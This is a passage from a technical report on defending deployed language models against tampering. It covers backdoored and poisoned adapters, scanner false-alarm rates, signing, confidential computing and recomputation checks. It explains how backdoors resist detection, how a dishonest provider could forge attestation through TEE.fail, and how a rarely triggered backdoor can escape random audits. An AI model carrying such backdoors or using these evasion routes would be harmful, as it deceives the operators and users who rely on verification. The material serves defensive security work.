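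Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) brought the idea closer to language models in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* by building a cryptographic check into a transformer. Even a tester with the weights couldn't feasibly work out how to trigger the backdoor, though they might still see that the model contains an unusual structure.

These results rule out any test guaranteed to find every backdoor. They have little bearing on backdoors made by ordinary fine-tuning, which often respond to partial triggers and leak their training data. An attacker who can get what they want from an easily made backdoor has little reason to build a cryptographic one while few people test for either.

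### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when poisoned models are rare. Malspark found five malicious models among 3,273,389 public repositories on Hugging Face. Those five contained malware or malicious chat templates, so the figure only illustrates rarity and doesn't measure how common weight backdoors are.

Suppose a scanner detects 99% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It would probably flag all five bad models, along with

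$$0.01 \times 3{,}273{,}384 \approx 32{,}700$$

clean ones. Only about one flagged model in 6,500 would be bad. For half of the flagged models to be bad, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1.5 per million. Showing with 95% confidence that a scanner is that accurate would take about two million clean models without a single false alarm. Lelle had four clean adapters in the main tests, and Bullwinkel and colleagues had 13 clean models.

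A hub could run a second, slower test on the flagged models. If that test also had a 1% false-alarm rate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, about 330 clean models would remain. But the mistakes may well be related, because an adapter with unusual training data could set off a false alarm in both tests.

A flag is more likely to be correct when there is already a specific reason for suspicion. If one in a hundred adapters from a certain kind of source were poisoned, half the adapters flagged by the same scanner would be poisoned. False alarms also cause much less trouble for a buyer than for a hub, because the buyer can pick another adapter, while the hub may have to explain to thousands of innocent publishers why it blocked their work.

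### What a buyer of adapters can check

The most useful check is to run the same prompts through the base model with and without the adapter, covering both the adapter's advertised task and unrelated ones. Refusals deserve particular attention, because models with some of the refusal backdoors in *ToxScreen* answered 23% to 45% of harmful requests even without a trigger. Adding a few random words to the prompts is also worthwhile, since a model that then stops refusing is unsafe whatever the cause.

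A trigger has to reach the model through its input, so a buyer can choose prefixes that an outsider could put in an email, a web page or a code file. Names of people, companies and products are also worth trying, because a backdoor can respond to a subject instead of a fixed phrase. In *ToxScreen*, a backdoor trained on one politician's name also responded to the names of other politicians, so the buyer may not need the exact name. For a security filter or another classifier, Lelle's two statistics are easy to calculate from the results.

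Microsoft's scanner is a reasonable addition for a whole or merged model, since it needs no clean reference. A weight scanner is worth using only if someone has calibrated it for the same base model and rank, which the adapter's configuration file normally lists. Benchmark scores are harder to interpret. Hughes and colleagues found that backdoors shifted TruthfulQA scores by up to 10%, but they measured the shift against a clean model with otherwise identical training, and a buyer rarely has such a model.

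If the training data is public, the buyer can train that clean version themselves and may then not need the stranger's adapter. Lelle's adapters needed only 546 examples and 200 training steps.

Buyers who do use the download should repeat the tests after merging, compressing or customising it, on the exact version that they will deploy.

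## Restricting and verifying write access

A model that passes every test can still change after deployment. Operators can restrict who may load adapters, update weights and register hooks, and they can check that the running model is the one they approved.

### Who may call the write functions

A server that handles customer requests rarely needs all of its write functions at once. Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the permissions that its job requires.

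| Function | Who normally needs it | Sensible restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Load or remove an adapter | Deployment software | Accept only files whose hashes are on an approved list |
| Choose an adapter for one request | Customers | Offer each customer only their own adapters |
| Update the weights | A training program | Disable it on servers that answer customers |
| Register a hook or add a steering vector | Researchers | Use a separate server |

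A password or key is a weak barrier by itself. One of the SGLang flaws exposed API keys, and the Starlette flaw let requests bypass some access checks. If the administrative functions accept connections only from a separate internal network, an outsider has to get into that network before exploiting either kind of flaw.

Two-person approval limits what one insider can do. It works best when both people approve the hash of a specific file and the inference engine loads only that file. Reinforcement learning changes the weights too often for people to approve each version, so they would have to approve the training program and then test the finished model.

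A useful log records who made each write, when they made it, and the hash of the weights before and after. The engine should send these entries to another machine so that an intruder on the server can't edit them. Even then, the log would not record a change made by code running inside a worker.

### Sharing a model that customers can steer

Some services let users write to a model's hidden states. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such service for research, called NDIF. Users write an experiment on their own computer and send it to a large model running elsewhere. The paper describes many users sharing the same loaded models at once.

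A service that lets users modify activations has to keep each user's changes from affecting other users' requests. Inference engines commonly stack the hidden states of several requests into one matrix. Suppose Alice's tokens occupy rows 1 to 32 and Bob's occupy rows 33 to 64. If Alice's code adds a steering vector to the whole matrix, it also steers Bob's reply, so the service must confine her changes to her own rows.

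With prefix caching, Bob's request could reuse KV cache entries that the engine computed from Alice's steered hidden states. The engine should reuse entries only for requests with the same steering, or give each user a separate cache. Weights are harder to share safely because an edit to the common copy affects every user. A service can instead apply each user's change as a separate adapter.

According to *NNsight and NDIF*, NDIF runs "intervention graphs", which are lists of operations on the model. A service can check such a list against a set of permitted operations more easily than it can check arbitrary Python code. The per-request steering in *vLLM-Lens* deals with the matrix problem. Customers considering such a service should also ask how it handles the cache and the weights.

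### Signing models and adapters

A digital signature ties a file's expected hash to a publisher's key or identity, which shows where the hash came from. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing models, developed by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and industry partners.

The signing software hashes every file in the model's folder and lists the results in a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. For files $f_1,\ldots,f_n$ and a hash function $H$, the manifest is

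$$M = \{(\text{path}_i,\,H(f_i)) : i=1,\ldots,n\}$$

The publisher signs a manifest that lists the hash of each file. The user's software checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest. Changing one weight or one line of a chat template produces a mismatch.

Publishers can sign models with ordinary key pairs, self-signed certificates or Sigstore, according to OpenSSF. Sigstore links a signature to an identity, such as an email account, that a login provider confirms. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of the model-signing tool. Users of the tool name the identity and login provider they expect, because a model presented as Meta's could carry a valid signature from someone else.

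NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF reports adding the signing format to Google's Kaggle. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) has published guidance for model producers and users, including maturity levels for adoption. None of this shows how many users check the signatures.

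According to Google (2025), the purpose of signing a model is to let users verify that they have exactly the model its developer created. A signature is still valid if the developer planted a backdoor, so Lelle's poisoned adapters could all have had valid signatures.

Signing would be much more useful if an intruder took over a model hub. The intruder could overwrite Meta's files but couldn't sign the replacements as Meta without its key or login. The protection depends on users refusing unsigned files, because the intruder could delete the signature. Merging a signed adapter into a signed model produces new weights that neither signature covers, so whoever merges them needs to sign the result.

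The same tools can sign steering vectors, although the eight steering libraries that Yan and colleagues audited check no signatures.

### Protecting a model while it runs

Signatures protect the model's files, but an intruder can alter the copy in memory. Confidential computing runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, the kind of protected hardware that NEAR AI uses. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works with Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics cards.

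The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system never has, and the hardware detects attempts to corrupt or rearrange that memory. The GPU starts in a confidential mode, and the hardware encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPU, and between GPUs.

When the virtual machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software being loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The GPU produces its own signed report. Anyone relying on the machine can compare the hash with the value they expect, a check called attestation. The GPU releases its session keys only after the checks succeed. The owner of a private model can also keep the weights encrypted and send the decryption key only to a machine that passes.

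Attestation relies on a measurement of the machine at launch, so it covers weights loaded later only if the measured software checks their hash or signature. Attestation also can't prevent an attack through a flaw in the approved software, like the one at NEAR AI.

Steering makes it especially important to specify what the attestation covers. In *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, Camargo (2026) proves that a change in token scores can imitate any shift in a model's output probabilities, as long as the original model could already produce the same tokens. If a model recommends brands A and B with equal probability, and a server adds 0.47 to A's score and subtracts 0.92 from B's, the probabilities become 80% and 20%. A model trained to prefer A could give the same probabilities, so customers who see only replies can't tell whether the provider steered the model or trained it. Camargo proposes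 attesting the steering policy along with the model and logging every change to the policy.

### What confidential computing costs

Asad and Grunseid ran the same workloads with and without protection on one machine that had eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. They work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, so they have an interest in reporting low figures.

| Workload on B200 GPUs | Cost of protection |
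|---|---|
| One GPU, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Four GPUs, tuned software | About 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, tuned software | About 3% |
| Untuned software or short replies to long prompts | 30–40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Much of the cost comes from sending instructions to the GPU. Each instruction took about 12 microseconds longer with protection on. In a test that sent 181 instructions for each step of generation, a step took 2.41 times as long. When the software packed the whole step into one prepared sequence, it took only 1.04 times as long. (The extra 12 microseconds explains only about 60% of the slowdown in the first case, and Asad and Grunseid call that figure a floor.)

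An older GPU gave less favourable results. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) report drops in total throughput of 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. They calculate these percentages relative to the slower speed; relative to normal speed, the drops are 15.0% and 17.5%. The wait for the first token rose by 21.8% and 27.8%. They had turned off Secure Boot, which helps prevent unauthorised software from loading at startup, so the test doesn't represent a fully secured machine.

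Neither study tested whether the protection works, and Asad and Grunseid also left out the time needed for attestation and startup. A large service would probably accept an overhead of a few per cent, but the overhead may be much higher for a company that deploys standard software without tuning it.

### Attacks on the protected hardware

Researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech showed in 2025 that someone with physical access to the machine can defeat this protection. SecurityWeek reports that their attack, *TEE.fail*, uses a device between the processor and its memory to record encrypted traffic and extract secret keys, including those that sign attestation reports. An attacker could then run a model without protection and still show customers a report that passes their checks.

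Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that the attacker must also compromise the operating system's kernel. That is difficult for most outsiders, but a hosting provider already controls the operating system and has the machine in its building. Attestation is therefore weakest against a dishonest provider, the party customers most need it to check. Neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix, according to SC Media.

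### Checking replies by running the model again

A customer who doubts the hardware's report can check the model's computation instead. The provider saves a small record of the model's activations while the model generates a reply. A verifier with a trusted copy of the weights runs the same prompt and reply through that copy and compares the resulting activations with the record. This is faster than generating the reply because the verifier can process all the tokens together.

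The numbers rarely match exactly because GPUs may add the same values in different orders, which slightly changes the rounding. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 identical requests to one model produced 80 different replies, even with random sampling turned off. A verifier must tolerate these differences without missing real changes.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records the 128 largest values in the last hidden state once every 32 tokens and encodes them in 258 bytes. The verifier counts how many of these values differ in their exponent, which gives a number's rough size, and rejects the reply if more than 38 do. It also limits the differences in the remaining digits. The method made no errors in tests. Honest runs on different GPUs and software had at most 28 exponent mismatches, while replies written with a hidden system prompt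 had at least 67 and those from a different model had at least 125.

Verification of this kind has also worked outside a benchmark. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) used TOPLOC while training a model on computers the project didn't control. The project could check random batches of work and penalise contributors whose results failed.

Records of hidden states show that the hidden states match a reply, but not that the model generated it. A dishonest provider could produce the text some other way and then run the genuine model over it to obtain a valid record.

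Karvonen and colleagues' Token-DiFR method checks the choice of tokens. Models usually add randomness when they pick a token, but the provider and verifier can generate the same random numbers from a shared seed. Let $\ell_i$ be the verifier's score for token $i$, $g_i$ the random number for that token and $T$ the temperature, which sets the amount of randomness. If the provider reports token $t$, the discrepancy is

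$$\delta = \max_i(\ell_i + Tg_i) - (\ell_t + Tg_t)$$

Suppose the verifier's best token scores 7.4. If the reported token scores 7.3, the discrepancy is 0.1, which rounding could explain. If it scores 3.0, the discrepancy is 4.4, which is much more suspicious. Honest runs agreed on over 98% of tokens, so the verifier averages the discrepancy over many tokens. It sets the threshold using runs from hardware it trusts.

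This method needs no extra record from the provider. After 300 tokens, it detected weights compressed to 4 bits with an AUC above 0.999. Smaller changes, such as compressing the KV cache to 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Customers can already check providers of open-weight models by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the need for a shared seed, but a dishonest provider could behave properly only at that setting.

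Activation-DiFR, by the same researchers, compares hidden states. A random matrix $P$ compresses each hidden state $a$ into a short fingerprint $Pa$, and the verifier measures how far this is from the fingerprint of the hidden state it computed itself. The method detected 4-bit compression from two tokens. To detect the 8-bit cache, it needed under half a byte per token when both sides used the same hardware. With different GPUs, it needed 7.25 bytes to reach an AUC of 0.999 on one model, compared with 32 bytes for TOPLOC.

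### Checks that need less from the customer

Checking a reply by recomputing it normally requires the weights and a powerful GPU. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to hidden states from every block of the model, so it can't alter them later without being caught. The verifier then picks layers to check and recomputes only a few of their values. On Llama-2-13B, verification took 12 milliseconds without a GPU, and the method added 0.97% to the provider's time.

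Baser and colleagues report that their method detected 96.02% of attacks, compared with 82.59% for TOPLOC. Ong and colleagues had reported a perfect score for TOPLOC, but on an easier set of changes. The new comparison needs independent confirmation because Baser and colleagues' table lists a 0% detection rate for comparing raw activations, a method they describe in the text as a high-accuracy upper bound.

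Cryptographic proofs can verify every operation, but zkLLM, the proof system in that comparison, took 803 seconds to produce a proof for the same model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) reduces the work by requiring proofs for only a random sample of requests. The auditor sends requests that look like ordinary customer requests, and the provider must prove how far its replies depart from the claimed model's token scores. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider stores hashes of hidden states at the boundaries between blocks of layers. The customer can recompute selected blocks inside protected hardware, within a tolerance for rounding.

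Another approach keeps a small part of the system in protected hardware and leaves the heavy work to an ordinary GPU. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) explains how the protected part can test the GPU. It stores ten inputs $m_i$ and their correct outputs $F(m_i)$, mixes them using random numbers $\alpha_i$ and hides the mixture among real inputs. Since $F$ is linear, the correct answer is easy to calculate:

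$$F\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i m_i\Big) = \sum_i \alpha_i F(m_i)$$

A wrong answer means the GPU didn't perform the intended operation. As its title indicates, the paper also reports weaknesses in schemes that rely on values prepared in advance.

### Small changes that may go unnoticed

Karvonen and colleagues tested compression, wrong sampling settings and simulated bugs, but not steering vectors or backdoors, so their detection rates don't directly apply to the attacks described here.

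A strong steering vector should be easy to see in the hidden states. In the earlier three-number example, steering changed $(2,4,1)$ to $(0.5,2,1)$. If the fingerprint measures the direction $(0.6,0,0.8)$, its reading falls from 2.0 to 1.1, a much larger change than rounding would cause. The very large random vectors in *The Rogue Scalpel* should also be easy to see if the record comes from the steered run.

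Ong and colleagues say that slight fine-tuning and minor prompt changes are much harder to detect than a different model. Baser and colleagues found that checking only the last layer can miss low-rank edits that barely change the final hidden state. Small changes are also harder to detect when verification allows for more kinds of hardware. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard Token-DiFR score missed a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1 when the honest runs came from several hardware setups, but detected it when the provider and verifier used the same setup.

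A dormant backdoor such as STEEREDIT's may not change the model's replies when the trigger is absent. Recomputing replies to prompts without the trigger would then reveal almost nothing, however strict the threshold. The hidden test inputs just described could also miss the backdoor if they resemble ordinary inputs.

The verifier must therefore happen to check a reply in which the backdoor was active. If it checks a random share $q$ of replies and the backdoor affects $k$ of them, the chance of checking at least one is

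$$1-(1-q)^k$$

An audit that checks a random 1% of replies has an 18% chance of including at least one affected reply if there are 20, and a 95% chance if there are 300. Even then, a single reply may be too short for a method that averages over thousands of tokens. An attacker who targets one customer a few times therefore has a good chance of escaping such an audit.

Recomputation also works only if the verifier's copy of the model is clean. If the provider and verifier downloaded the same backdoored file, their results will match.

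### Official guidance

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels, each meant to withstand a more capable attacker than the last. It focuses mainly on theft, but some of its advice, such as keeping the weights on fewer systems and giving fewer people access, also limits tampering. Stopping people from copying weights out of a company doesn't stop an engineer inside it from changing them, so a developer needs to assess the two risks separately.

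*Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, CISA and agencies in other countries, advises developers to compute and share hashes or signatures of their models as soon as training ends. Users can later check a model against these for tampering, but changes in a running model's memory need other controls.

### Which defence works against which write

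In this table, a poisoned file can be a model, an adapter, a steering vector or a sparse autoencoder. The entries assume that the operator has set up each defence properly.

| Defence | Poisoned file from its publisher | Genuine file replaced on a hub or disk | Intruder's change in memory | Provider's secret change | Memory fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and two-person approval | Does not address | Stops people without permission | Stops misuse of write functions, but not an intruder running code in a worker | Does not address | Does not address |
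| Signatures and hashes | Does not address | Detects | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address |
| Confidential computing with attestation | Does not address | Detects, if the measured software checks the file | Stops an intruder on the host, but not one inside the protected environment | Stops or detects, unless the provider breaks the hardware's protection | Detects corruption of the protected main memory |
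| Recomputation with a trusted copy | Detects only if the copy is a clean original | Detects large effects in checked replies | Detects large effects in checked replies | Detects large effects if it also checks the choice of tokens | Detects large effects in checked replies |
| Scanners and behavioural tests | Detects some | Detects some | Usually does not address | Detects some changes that affect many replies | Does not address |
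| Training a model to notice injected vectors, as Fonseca Rivera and Africa did | Detects some steering vectors | Detects some steering vectors | Detects some, if the intruder can't alter the model's answer | Does not address | Does not address |
| Error-correcting memory and block-table checks | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address | Stops most single-bit errors and wrong table entries |
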